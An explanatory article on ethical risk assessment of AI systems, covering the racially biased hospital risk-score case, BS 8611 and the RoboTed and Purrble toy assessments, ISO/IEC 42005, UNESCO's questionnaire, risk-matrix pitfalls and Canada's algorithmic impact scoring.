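# Ethical risk assessment of AI systems before and after deployment

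## What is an ethical risk assessment of an AI system?

An ethical risk assessment of an AI system is a documented procedure for finding, rating and reducing the ways the system could harm or wrong people. The assessors ask who could suffer, how badly and how likely, what can be done about it, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It is one type of impact assessment, alongside algorithmic, data protection and fundamental rights assessments. Companies, public bodies and universities carry out these assessments, some because the law requires it and others by choice.

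Many of these harms involve no malfunction. In one well-studied case, US health systems used a commercial program to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which offers specially trained nurses and extra primary-care visits to people with complex illnesses. The program gave each patient a risk score. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and sent the cases of those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

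The program did what it was designed to do, which was to predict medical costs accurately. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, according to study pages reproduced in Autor's *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025). The program did not use race as an input. But US health care spends about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost predictions underestimated Black patients' need. At the same score, Black patients were sicker on average than White patients. Cost was an ordinary choice of what to predict. Obermeyer explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost figures exist in many data sets and need no cleaning.

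When the researchers simulated a selection with no such gap in health, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The results are therefore limited evidence about other products. The finding is firmer for this product because the manufacturer confirmed it by repeating the analysis on its own national data, which covered about 3.7 million insured patients.

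### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and harm is the damage itself. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) illustrates the difference with a language model. The hazard is that the model produces text biased against some groups. The risk depends on how likely this is to lead to, say, incitement or discrimination, and on how severe the injuries would be. An ethical hazard is a feature or use of a system that could cause physical, psychological, social or rights-related harm. In the hospital case, the hazard was the use of cost as a stand-in for medical need, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) treats as a well-known example of "label bias". The harm was that sick people did not get care they needed.

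The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) vocabulary entry *risk* (2013) defines risk as a "combination" of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and the EU AI Act uses nearly the same wording. Severity depends partly on whether people can recover. The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) describes a European scheme for product injuries with four severity categories that depend on factors such as reversibility. Likelihood differs between people because the same hazard does not reach everyone equally. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) borrows a model from climate research that separates the hazard from exposure (who or what it might affect), vulnerability and response.

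A mitigation is a measure meant to make a harm less likely, less severe or easier to repair. Inherent risk is the risk before any mitigation, and residual risk is what remains once the mitigations are in place and working. A mitigation can be in place without working for everyone. In the hospital case, the doctor's review of middling scores may have helped some patients whom the program had underrated, but it could not help a sick patient below the 55th percentile, because the program never referred that patient's case for review.

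These terms can mislead because they come from fields that mostly protect organisations. *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines inherent risk as a risk "to an entity" before management acts on it. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of assessment methods by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, recommends asking "a risk to who?", because a technology company may take "risk" to mean lawsuits or bad publicity. Here it means risk to the people the system acts on or whom its use affects. An assessment is one part of risk management, the continuous process by which an organisation handles all its risks.

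### Expected harm and failed responsibility

People agree less on what makes a risk *ethical*. On one view, ethical risk is ordinary risk with a longer list of harms. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines AI risk as the probability of an error, malfunction or exploitation multiplied by the expected impact, and it counts psychological damage and damage to groups and to society as harms. BS 8611, a British standard on robot ethics, uses a similar type of definition. An assessor who takes this view lists the possible harms, estimates a probability *p* and a severity *s* for each, and compares the products *p × s*.

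Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) object that this leaves out wrongs, which can occur without harm, as when a reckless driver happens to hit nobody. They instead define ethical risk as the possibility that one stakeholder in an AI system fails in an ethical responsibility towards another. Stakeholders are all the people and groups who affect the system or are affected by its use. They may have a responsibility to one another to prevent a future harm, explain what happened, accept blame, or provide compensation. People are *at* ethical risk when they depend on someone else's decisions about the system and that person could let them down.

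Douglas and colleagues look for these dependencies by asking who decides on each risk, who benefits from it and who bears it. They adapt four patterns of dependency from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff.

| Pattern | Who decides | Who benefits | Who bears the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | Developer | Surgeon and patient | Surgeon and patient | Software designs a surgical robot's attachment for one patient |
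| Guarantor | Microsoft | Users of its AI tools | Microsoft | Microsoft promises to pay users' legal costs if their output infringes copyright |
| Negative externality | Developer | Developer | Technician who 3D-prints the attachment | The software produces a flawed design |
| Adjudicatory | Regulator | Those who gain from the system | Other people | A regulator permits or forbids an AI system |

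Dependency alone is not a wrong, but it becomes what they call domination when the person deciding has arbitrary power, which no effective and commonly known rules constrain. Their example is a robotaxi service in a suburb. Passengers depend on the developer, but they chose to ride and the developer is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers did not choose the service and cannot keep the cars off their streets, short of campaigning for a ban. Traffic law is the main limit on what the developer may impose on them.

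The robotaxi is a better argument for this account than the reckless driver. An expected-harm calculation made before the drive would have counted the danger of reckless driving, whatever happened afterwards. But suppose a robotaxi's passenger and a pedestrian face the same probability of the same injury. Then *p × s* is the same for both, even though the passenger agreed to the risk and the pedestrian did not.

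The concept of responsibility also helps clarify the hospital case. Douglas and colleagues distinguish being accountable, which means owing an explanation, from being blameworthy, which requires that one knew of the likely effects or reasonably could have known. The manufacturer had left race out and followed industry practice, so it might seem accountable but not blameworthy. However, Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known of the spending gap for at least two decades, so it is an open question whether a developer of health software should have known of it too.

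The account has a practical weakness because it doesn't measure how serious a failure is. A trivial lapse and a lethal one are both failures of responsibility, and people disagree about what they owe each other. Clarke (2019), a consultant writing on responsible AI, holds that ethical analysis gives organisations only limited guidance and that adapted forms of established risk assessment work much better. He is surely right when the task is to rank a list of hazards. But a ranking covers only the risks somebody thought to list, and asking who decides and who bears the consequences is a good way to find more. A usable procedure needs both estimates of harm and questions about responsibility, which is why its definition covers harming *or* wrongdoing.

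### How it differs from other reviews

The hospital program could have passed several other kinds of review. A technical evaluation measures how well a system performs on a chosen metric, and here the metric was the problem. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) calls for tying each measure to the hazard and harm it is supposed to reveal. In this case, that would have meant recognizing that errors in predicted cost do not reveal untreated illness. Good performance figures can leave the same gap in other systems. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a British government fairness assessment, reports that a benefits model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, but that figure alone does not show which honest claimants the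 model flags by mistake.

A research ethics committee reviews studies before they begin, usually only to protect the people who take part. Under the Common Rule, the US federal regulations on human research, a committee weighing a study's risks should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. It could approve the training of a face-recognition model on consenting volunteers without considering the strangers whom police might later use it to identify. A hospital that buys software to run a care programme is not doing research, so its research ethics committee would ordinarily not see the purchase.

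EU law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. That wording is broad enough to include discrimination, and good assessors would have raised it in a case like the hospital's. But a DPIA is required only when personal data is processed, and most of its questions are about that data. For the software that designs surgical attachments, a DPIA would cover the patient's scans but not whether the attachment might snap during the operation.

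Audits tend to come later. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes them as usually involving outside scrutiny of a system already in use, either to test a hypothesis about its behaviour or to check that a team completed the required steps. The work by Obermeyer and colleagues was in effect an audit of the first kind. It succeeded, but it came after the product was in wide use and relied on access to the program's inputs, outputs and objective that outside researchers rarely get. An audit of the second kind would have found nothing wrong if the required steps had not included a check for racial disparities.

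An ethical risk assessment might have missed the fault too. To catch it, someone taking part would have had to know about the spending gap and ask what the cost figure was standing in for. The assessment's only advantage is that this question is within its scope from the start. In practice, the boundaries between types of review are unclear, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found no common vocabulary. A document titled "impact assessment" may contain any of these reviews.

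### Where the procedure comes from

Ethical risk assessment of AI systems is modelled on environmental impact assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of the effects of major projects, and of the alternatives, before going ahead. The US Supreme Court later confirmed that an agency that had properly assessed the effects could still choose the damaging option. Many countries copied the law. Privacy regulators adopted this kind of assessment in the 1990s, and the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) in EU law developed from it.

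Human rights impact assessment began in international development work, and the UN's Guiding Principles of 2011 gave companies a reason to use it on their own products. In 2019 the consultancy BSR assessed a Google tool for recognising celebrities in images, and recommended limiting its database to people who voluntarily sought media attention. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that BSR assessed the tool only once, before launch, with no clear requirement to study how customers used it afterwards. Canada made algorithmic impact assessment compulsory for many federal automated decisions from April 2020. More recent frameworks include the international standard ISO/IEC 42005 and the fundamental rights impact assessment that the EU AI Act requires of certain deployers (organisations that use high-risk systems). Like environmental impact assessments, AI assessments are written before a decision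 is made, and it is similarly uncertain whether they will change it.

### Three stages, and the problem of timing

AI research often has no starting point as clear as the start of construction on a dam, so assessors need a way to describe how far along the work is. Many use the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s for space hardware and that the European Commission later adopted, in a nine-step form, for research funding. At level 1 researchers have observed basic principles, and by level 3 they have an experimental proof of concept. Levels 4 to 6 run from laboratory tests to a demonstration in realistic conditions. At level 7 a prototype runs in its real setting, at level 8 the system is complete and qualified, and at level 9 it has been proven in use.

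Three broader stages fit roughly over these steps:

- **Basic research** (about levels 1 to 3) aims at knowledge, with no particular product or user in view. A mathematical study of why large neural networks generalise to new data is an example.
- **Precompetitive research** (about levels 4 to 6) is applied work on methods and prototypes that are not yet products, often shared between firms or with universities. The surgical-attachment software would belong here while a university and a robot maker tried it out on plastic models.
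- **Deployment** (about levels 7 to 9) puts a system to real use on or by people, inside or outside the organisation that made it. The hospital program and the British benefits model are both deployed systems.

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) fit ethical risk assessment only loosely because they describe a technology's maturity, not the stakes of using it. A trial at level 7 may already affect real patients. A language model that is fully mature as a writing aid is closer to level 4 when somebody first proposes using it to sort emergency calls.

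The stages matter because, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), a technology is easy to change early in its life, when nobody can foresee much of what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, people and institutions have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Someone assessing a theorem about neural networks has almost nothing definite to examine. There is plenty to examine in a benefits system that has been in service for ten years, but much of the harm may already have happened.

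Software is a partial exception to this rule. After the manufacturer of the hospital program accepted the finding, it worked with the researchers on a version that kept the same data and training process but predicted a mixture of health and cost. In the manufacturer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new version reduced that excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent. The technical repair was simple, but the researchers had needed unusual access to the program to discover the problem, and the new version could not give past patients the care they had missed.

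According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, Sweden's social insurance agency introduced a system for scoring benefit claimants for fraud in 2013. In November 2024, journalists reported that it wrongly singled out women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes, among others. The data protection authority opened an inspection in June 2025, and the agency withdrew the system during the inspection, twelve years after introducing it. The authority then closed the case because the risks had ceased, without ruling on whether the system's use had been lawful.

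Assessors therefore have to examine a system more than once and expect different things each time. This is usually called proportionality, which means that the effort and depth of an assessment should match the stakes and what can be known. For the neural-network theorem, that may mean a page of notes and a date for reassessment. For the hospital program, someone needed to check its scores against actual illness before any patient was turned away.

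## How is an assessment carried out, step by step?

An ethical risk assessment usually has eight steps. The assessors describe the system, list the people it could affect, find the hazards, analyse each one, choose mitigations, judge the residual risk, decide what to do, and set a date or event for review. The middle steps come from safety engineering. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) describe risk assessment in that field as three stages: identifying hazards, judging how serious and acceptable the resulting risks are, and working out how to reduce them. The other steps make clear what the assessors are examining and what their findings will lead to.

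| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | Design documents, intended uses, foreseeable misuse | An agreed account of what the system does, for whom and where |
| List those affected | The description and knowledge of the setting | Groups of people, including those who never use the system |
| Find hazards | The description, the list of people, a checklist or set of prompts | A list of hazards and the harm each could cause |
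| Analyse each hazard | Test results, past incidents, research, the views of affected people | A rating for each hazard, with reasons |
| Choose mitigations | The rated hazards | Design changes, safeguards and instructions |
| Judge the residual risk | Evidence that the mitigations work | A new rating for each hazard |
| Decide | The residual risks and the expected benefits | Approval, approval with conditions, redesign or refusal |
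| Set the review | The decision and the assumptions behind it | A date, and a list of changes that would bring the review forward |

Assessors usually return to earlier steps, because a hazard may show that the description was too narrow, and a mitigation may create a new hazard.

### How BS 8611 extends safety engineering

Engineers have long had standards for assessing physical danger, such as ISO 12100 for machinery and ISO 14971 for medical devices. BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots from the British Standards Institution (BSI), applies the same method to other kinds of harm. It defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment. BSI (2023) leaves injury prevention to the safety standards but still counts physical hazards as ethical hazards, because a dangerous machine also causes fear and stress. For example, a robot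 arm can frighten the people who work beside it even if it never touches them.

The core of the guide is a table of hazards. The 2016 edition listed 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, loss of privacy, addiction and loss of employment. Each entry gives the risk, a mitigation and a way to check the mitigation. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on the engineering site MachineBuilding.net, reproduces the entry for a robot that wrongly trusts a human. The risk is that a malicious or incompetent person controls the robot. The mitigation is to build in a model of appropriate human control, and the check is software verification and expert guidance.

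Checks of this sort are harder to make than safety tests, such as loading a guard rail until it bends. According to the article, a precise ethical specification for a robot may be difficult to obtain, and different users may judge the same robot differently.

BS 8611 is guidance, so nobody can claim to comply with it. The first edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), did not cover autonomous systems without a body, so an assessor of the hospital program would have had to adapt it. In March 2023, BSI replaced that edition with a revision that updated the hazard table, the ethical guidelines and the advice on verification, because new types of robot had brought new ethical hazards.

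### Describing the system and listing those affected

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. It also works as a child minder, letting parents elsewhere watch, listen and speak through it. It has cameras for eyes, motorised limbs for crawling, a Wi-Fi connection and a chatbot that runs on remote servers.

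Most of the hazards Winfield and Winkle found follow directly from this description. People can trip over a toy that crawls, and hackers can reach a toy with Wi-Fi. An incomplete description therefore weakens every later step. The most common fault is to record only what the designers intended and leave out foreseeable misuse, which anyone who knows the users could predict. For example, a parent might go out and leave RoboTed in charge of a toddler. Another fault is to describe the purpose and the mechanism without comparing them. In the hospital case, an assessor who wrote "find patients who need extra care" beside "predict cost" would have had a reason to ask whether the two matched.

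Buyers may also not know what is inside the product. UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire mainly for public officials who buy AI systems, includes a table for third-party components and their risks. Its example is a ready-made language component with biases from its training data, which the project team cannot control.

The most common mistake in listing affected people is to stop at the users. UNESCO divides affected parties into three groups. Primary parties build, buy or use the system, secondary parties include their families and others who depend on them, and the third group is people nobody expected the system to affect. UNESCO also asks who has the least power to influence the system's development. Winfield and Winkle skip this step and go straight from RoboTed's functions to its hazards. Their privacy entry covers the children who live with the toy, but not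 a visiting friend who plays in front of the same cameras and whose parents have not consented.

### Finding and analysing the hazards

Winfield and Winkle identified thirteen hazards and grouped them as physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental. They rated four hazards as high, eight as medium and one as low. The table lists eight of them.

| Hazard | What could happen | Level | Proposed change |
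|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling toy | Medium | Make an audible crawling sound |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Add a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
| Deception | The child believes that RoboTed has feelings for her | Medium | Stop the chatbot from using phrases such as "I like you" |
| Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Notify her when they connect, and use their own voices |
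| Over-trust by parents | They come to rely on the child-minder function | High | Remove the function |
| Uncanny valley | An almost lifelike toy frightens the child | Low | Hold early trials with children; use a cartoon voice |
| Weak security | Hackers take over the sensors and controls | High | Add strong encryption and password protection |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can investigate an accident | High | Build in a secure data logger |

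The child's over-trust shows why this step takes imagination. She might tell the bear a secret while her parents are listening, or, when they are not listening, tell it something she wants them to know but is too embarrassed to say in person. Neither case involves a technical fault, and an assessor would find them only by thinking about how a child understands the toy.

A common mistake is to treat a published list of hazards as complete. At least five of the thirteen RoboTed hazards were not in BS 8611: the uncanny valley, weak security, lack of transparency, and the difficulty of repairing and of recycling the toy. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2025) make the broader criticism that BS 8611 lists ethical hazards without describing a process for finding them. They adapt HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), a safety engineering process in which a group applies fixed guide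 words to each part of a system. In their version, the group applies each of the words *more*, *less*, *early*, *late*, *opposite*, *different*, *in addition* and *never* to the robot's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy, and compares the result with what the user expects.

In the trials, one function was a robot coach that suggests stretching exercises when its user has not moved for a while. Applying *more* to this function raises the question "what if the robot did this more often than the user expects?" Participants identified hazards such as users losing concentration because of repeated interruptions, or no longer noticing their own bodies' signals to move. The method is easy to learn, but the evidence for it is limited. The participants were five university researchers and thirteen secondary-school pupils, whereas Menon and colleagues expect many users of such robots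 to be old, frail or otherwise vulnerable.

The analysis of each hazard often fails because a single rating combines several judgements, so a reader who sees only "High" cannot tell whether the assessors expect a harm to be common, severe or both. Winfield and Winkle introduce their levels as ratings of likelihood, but they recommend removing the child-minder function because "the risk and its consequences" are so great, which also takes severity into account. BS 8611 may have encouraged this, because it defines ethical risk as a probability that depends on the frequency and severity of people's *exposure* to a hazard, which is different from the severity of the harm.

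Psychological hazards are particularly hard to rate. Winfield and Winkle note that there are no agreed measures for over-trust or the uncanny valley, and that cultural differences may make some people less vulnerable than others. They conclude that designers should involve a wide range of potential users, as well as psychologists or social scientists, rather than rely on their own judgement. This is good advice, but they did not follow it when rating RoboTed's hazards, so those ratings are the opinions of two roboticists.

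### Choosing mitigations and judging what remains

BS 8611 ranks mitigations as safety engineering does. Designers should first try to remove the hazard through the design itself. If that is not practicable, they should add safeguards and also give users information. Removing RoboTed's child-minder function is a design change, encryption is a safeguard, and advising parents to supervise battery charging is information. Information is the weakest protection because it depends on people reading and remembering it. Some people around a robot, such as small children, will not be able to read a manual or understand a warning signal, as BS 8611 acknowledges.

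Mitigations can also conflict with one another. Winfield and Winkle want RoboTed to delete personal data as soon as it has used it, to protect privacy, but they also want it to keep a log of its actions, to make accidents easier to investigate. They reduce the conflict by storing the log only inside the toy and keeping only the last few hours. They do not comment on a conflict created by the sleep function, which is meant to limit play. A bear that "needs to sleep" sounds alive, and this could strengthen the child's belief that it has feelings. Assessors can catch such problems by searching the mitigations themselves for hazards.

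The next step is to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after mitigation. The common mistake is to assume that a planned mitigation will work. When the bear falls asleep, the child might go back to her family or sit beside it and wait for it to wake up, and only a trial would show which. The RoboTed assessment does not reach this step, because it rates each hazard only once and does not rate the residual risk. It therefore supports the claim that ethical risk assessment can improve a design, but does not show that the improved toy would be acceptable.

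BS 8611 offers two tests of acceptability. Ethical risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, and a robot's ethical risk should not exceed that of a human doing the same thing. The comparison with a human works best when a robot takes over an existing job. As a child minder, RoboTed would be compared with a babysitter. It could not pull a child away from a hot stove as a babysitter could, which supports the decision to remove the child-minding function.

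That decision is the most impressive result of the exercise, because many assessments produce only additions such as warnings and settings. It was also easy to make, since no company had invested in the function or advertised it. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in a later paper on the method, *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, that applying every mitigation might make a toy harder to sell, and that it is an open question whether companies could still earn an adequate return. A decision step fails when commercial pressure makes approval the only possible outcome.

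### From an imaginary toy to real robots

The 2022 paper also applied the method to Purrble, a commercially available plush animal that helps children calm themselves. Purrble vibrates like a fast heartbeat when it is "anxious" and slows down as the child strokes it. Its program is a simple counter that adds a point when somebody touches the toy's back and subtracts 20 when somebody turns the toy upside down. Purrble has no network connection and stores no data, so the assessors found no privacy or security hazards.

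Winfield and colleagues instead found hazards that arise indirectly from a toy's role in a child's life. A child who depends on Purrble might become more anxious when the battery dies, which would reverse the toy's purpose. Adults might use it as a quick fix without addressing the cause of the distress. Other children might see it as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner. Winfield and colleagues say that such hazards are hard to identify from BS 8611 alone, and credit their discovery to the mix of disciplines among the eleven co-authors. They could not settle on a rating for the risk that Purrble would disturb family relationships, because it depends on the family, so they entered "L/M/H" and left the question for a separate study.

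Using a real product also limited the assessment. To make the proposed changes, such as washable fur and thicker padding over the battery pack, the manufacturer, Sproutel, would have had to alter a toy it was already selling, and the paper does not report that it did. For ordinary hazards such as choking, the assessors relied on Sproutel's statement that it held the necessary safety certificates. Two of the assessors had published research on the toy's design, so they knew it well but were not independent of it.

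Purrble illustrates the review step better than RoboTed does. Winfield and colleagues name several events that should reopen the toy's assessment. If it gained a network connection, somebody would need to examine privacy and security. If sales grew, its single-use electronics would become a larger environmental problem. If groups other than children began using it, they would need their own assessment. A review date alone could miss all of these events, and listing them is useful only if somebody is responsible for noticing them.

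McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, applied the method in the radiology department of a European hospital. They began with an ethics canvas, a worksheet that prompts a group to discuss how a technology could affect different people. With it, they identified 49 likely effects on the main stakeholders, 11 ways in which failure or misuse could affect the service, and 8 mitigations. They then used the BS 8611 method to identify 9 risks with a high likelihood and 8 more mitigations.

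McGinn and colleagues conclude that the two tools complement each other, since the canvas starts from people's own concerns and BS 8611 gives a broader, more systematic view. The canvas exercise did miss some mitigations, as the BS 8611 exercise added 8 more. However, the BS 8611 exercise came second, so some of those 8 may have come from spending more time thinking about the same robot.

### Fitting the procedure into an organisation

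An organisation with dozens of AI systems must also decide which ones to assess, when, and who approves the results. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (May 2025), gives guidance on these decisions to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the standard does not require certification.

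About half of the process comes before anyone examines a particular system:

1. The organisation documents its procedure and connects it to its other management processes.
2. It decides when assessments will take place and what each will cover.
3. It allocates responsibilities.
4. It sets thresholds for sensitive uses, which could seriously harm people or society, and for restricted uses, which laws, policies or contracts limit.
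5. The assessors carry out the assessment and analyse the results.
6. They record and report their findings, and the responsible people approve or reject them.
7. The organisation monitors the system and reviews the assessment.

CMS lists design, deployment and any significant change as the main occasions for an assessment. The final draft of the standard, which ISO/IEC issued in January 2025, lists many changes that should prompt a reassessment, including changes in the intended use, the users, the data, the system's performance, the setting, the law and the places where the organisation operates. If a hospital began to use its care-programme scores to plan staffing, that would be a new use even though the software was the same. The draft recommends completing the reassessment before making the change. This is possible for planned changes, but a fall in performance or a shift in the patient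 population is unplanned, and the organisation will discover it only if it is measuring both.

Under the final draft, the organisation "should consider" reassessment after such changes, although CMS's summary describes it as required.

The draft lets organisations reserve full assessments for high-risk systems, provided that they document what counts as high-risk. They can sort the systems with a shorter assessment (triage). This saves effort, but a system wrongly rated low-risk skips the search for hazards. The hospital program would have passed a short form whose only question was whether the system used race as an input.

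The results then feed into the organisation's general risk management, which has its own standard, ISO/IEC 23894. The two processes can record different consequences of the same event. For example, if a benefits agency's software flagged an honest claimant for fraud, the impact assessment would record lost income and distress, while the agency's risk register might record the chance of a lawsuit. Managers who saw only the register might give low priority to a group of claimants who rarely sue. To guard against this, the final draft includes making the impact assessment itself available to management reviews among the responsibilities to allocate.

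The standard also includes guidance on coordinating the work with privacy, security, human rights and environmental assessments. A team that has already described a system's data for a DPIA can reuse the description. Reusing the conclusions takes more care, because a finding that the agency stores claimants' data lawfully does not show that its fraud flags are fair.

### UNESCO's questions before and after deployment

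UNESCO's assessment covers much of the same ground, but officials first consider whether to use AI for the task at all. They must say whether they considered simpler methods and options without algorithms, and why they prefer the one they chose. They must also say whether the system is intended for social scoring or mass surveillance, and whether others could adapt it for either purpose. UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* rules out both uses. If decisions could be irreversible or a matter of life and death, a human must have the final say. Officials can therefore reject a system before anyone has listed a hazard. The RoboTed assessment started from a finished product idea, so it could lead to the removal of a function but was unlikely to cover whether a child needed a robot bear.

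During a purchase, officials can send parts of the questionnaire to bidders, use the answers to choose between them, and write the necessary mitigations into the contract. UNESCO accepts that buyers often can't answer the technical questions themselves. They then rely on answers from companies that want the contract, which is the weakness of this arrangement.

For each possible harm, officials rate how serious, widespread and likely it is, and how easily people could recover from it. They also record which extreme cases would justify stopping the system immediately and which would call for investigation and redress, with a deadline for the redress. These plans are more useful when officials make them before deployment, because the people who run a system have strong reasons to keep it going once a service depends on it. The assessment also covers whether people can appeal against a decision,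 who reviews complaints and how long a correction takes.

UNESCO wants officials to revisit the assessment regularly after deployment. They must then say how well the system has achieved its aim, whether anyone has tested it again since it came into use, and whether the planned consultation with affected people took place. Asking about effectiveness as well as harms is important because even a small risk is hard to justify if the system does not do its job. UNESCO also encourages governments to publish the completed assessment. All of this is voluntary unless a government makes it compulsory. UNESCO also allows the level of detail to vary with a project's urgency as well as its expected impacts, which an agency in a hurry could use as an excuse for a thin assessment.

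The value of the answers also depends on how carefully officials read the questions. One question is whether accuracy, or any other performance measure, differs between groups. The supplier of the hospital program could truthfully have answered that its cost predictions were equally accurate across groups. Only the next question, about discriminatory effects on any group, would have given anyone a reason to look beyond those predictions.

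## How are ethical risks rated, and when is a risk acceptable?

RoboTed's single ratings combined likelihood with severity. Many organisations separate the two with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The organisation gives each cell a rating in advance, such as low, medium or high, and assessors rate a hazard by placing it in the grid. A common variant numbers the steps on each side from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers, so a hazard with likelihood 3 and severity 4 scores 12 out of 25. Managers then set one score below which the project goes ahead, and another above which it needs changes or a senior person's approval.

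Each step on a rating scale needs a definition, or assessors will supply their own. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts a severity scale from Britain's National Health Service. Harm of low severity adds one to three days to a hospital stay. High severity means long-term disability or more than 15 extra days, and very high severity means death, irreversible effects or harm to a large number of patients. These definitions work for physical injuries, but humiliation and unfair treatment have no measure equivalent to a day in hospital, so ratings of those harms depend much more on the assessor.

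### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

The numbers in a matrix are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying likelihood by severity treats it as twice as bad, so the ranking of hazards can depend on how the steps are numbered. Suppose a frequent nuisance has likelihood 5 and severity 2, and a rare but serious injury has likelihood 2 and severity 4. The nuisance scores 10 and the injury 8. If the five severity steps were numbered 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 instead, the nuisance would score 15 and the injury 60, even though the judgments about both hazards were the same. Vatanpour and colleagues used an even steeper scale, from 10 for very low severity to 100,000 for very high.

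Even with well-chosen numbers, very different risks can get similar scores. Vatanpour and colleagues applied their scale to infections from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. HIV had a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, for a score of 0.1. The SEN virus, in the lowest severity class, had a frequency of two in a hundred, for a score of 0.2. These scores may be reasonable estimates of average harm, but a blood service would not treat a rare fatal infection and a common trivial one as the same sort of problem.

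A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that this is a particular danger when severe harms are rarer than mild ones. They often are, because people have already worked to prevent them. Suppose that risk is severity times frequency, that both run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and that "high" begins at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 gets a low rating because it is low on both scales, but its risk is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 gets a medium rating because it is high on one scale, even though its risk is only 0.09.

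The blood data had this pattern, with a strong negative correlation (−0.81) between frequency and severity. The matrix still ranked the real infections correctly, although its "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. Vatanpour and colleagues found wrongly ordered risks only after adding hypothetical infections to fill gaps in the data. They conclude that organisations should keep the matrix but use it only to inform decisions. That is reasonable for blood, where the frequencies have been measured. Ethical risk assessors rarely have such measurements, so they would not notice if their matrix ranked two hazards wrongly. Cox also found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions.

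The likelihood and severity scores in a risk matrix don't record who suffers the harm. The NHS guidance calls for a matrix that can cover clinical, financial and reputational risks, so bad publicity for a hospital can score the same as an injury to a patient. According to the international standard on risk assessment techniques, risks with different kinds of consequence are hard to compare. A harm that affects one patient in a hundred also gets the same likelihood score whether it could happen to anybody or only affects members of one minority.

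JPT's *Risk management*, a review of how the oil and gas industry uses risk matrices, concludes that some of their flaws can be corrected and others are harder to fix. Better definitions and wider numerical scales help with the arithmetic, but they don't show who bears the harm, so assessors have to record that separately.

### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government adds up points instead of using a matrix. Under its rules on automated decisions, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a system into use. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

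The risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169 points. Questions about data can contribute 55 points, impact 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, of which 10 are for consultation and 67 for measures such as audit trails, bias checks and a way to appeal. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing:

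- mitigation score below 80 per cent of the maximum: final score = raw score
- mitigation score of 80 per cent or more: final score = 0.85 × raw score

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four levels, and the level determines the safeguards. The government amended these rules in June 2025, according to *Progress on AI in government*. The table combines the current score ranges with the main requirements in the government's proposed wording, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

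| Level | Score | Expert review before launch | Final decision about a person | Approval of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
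| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

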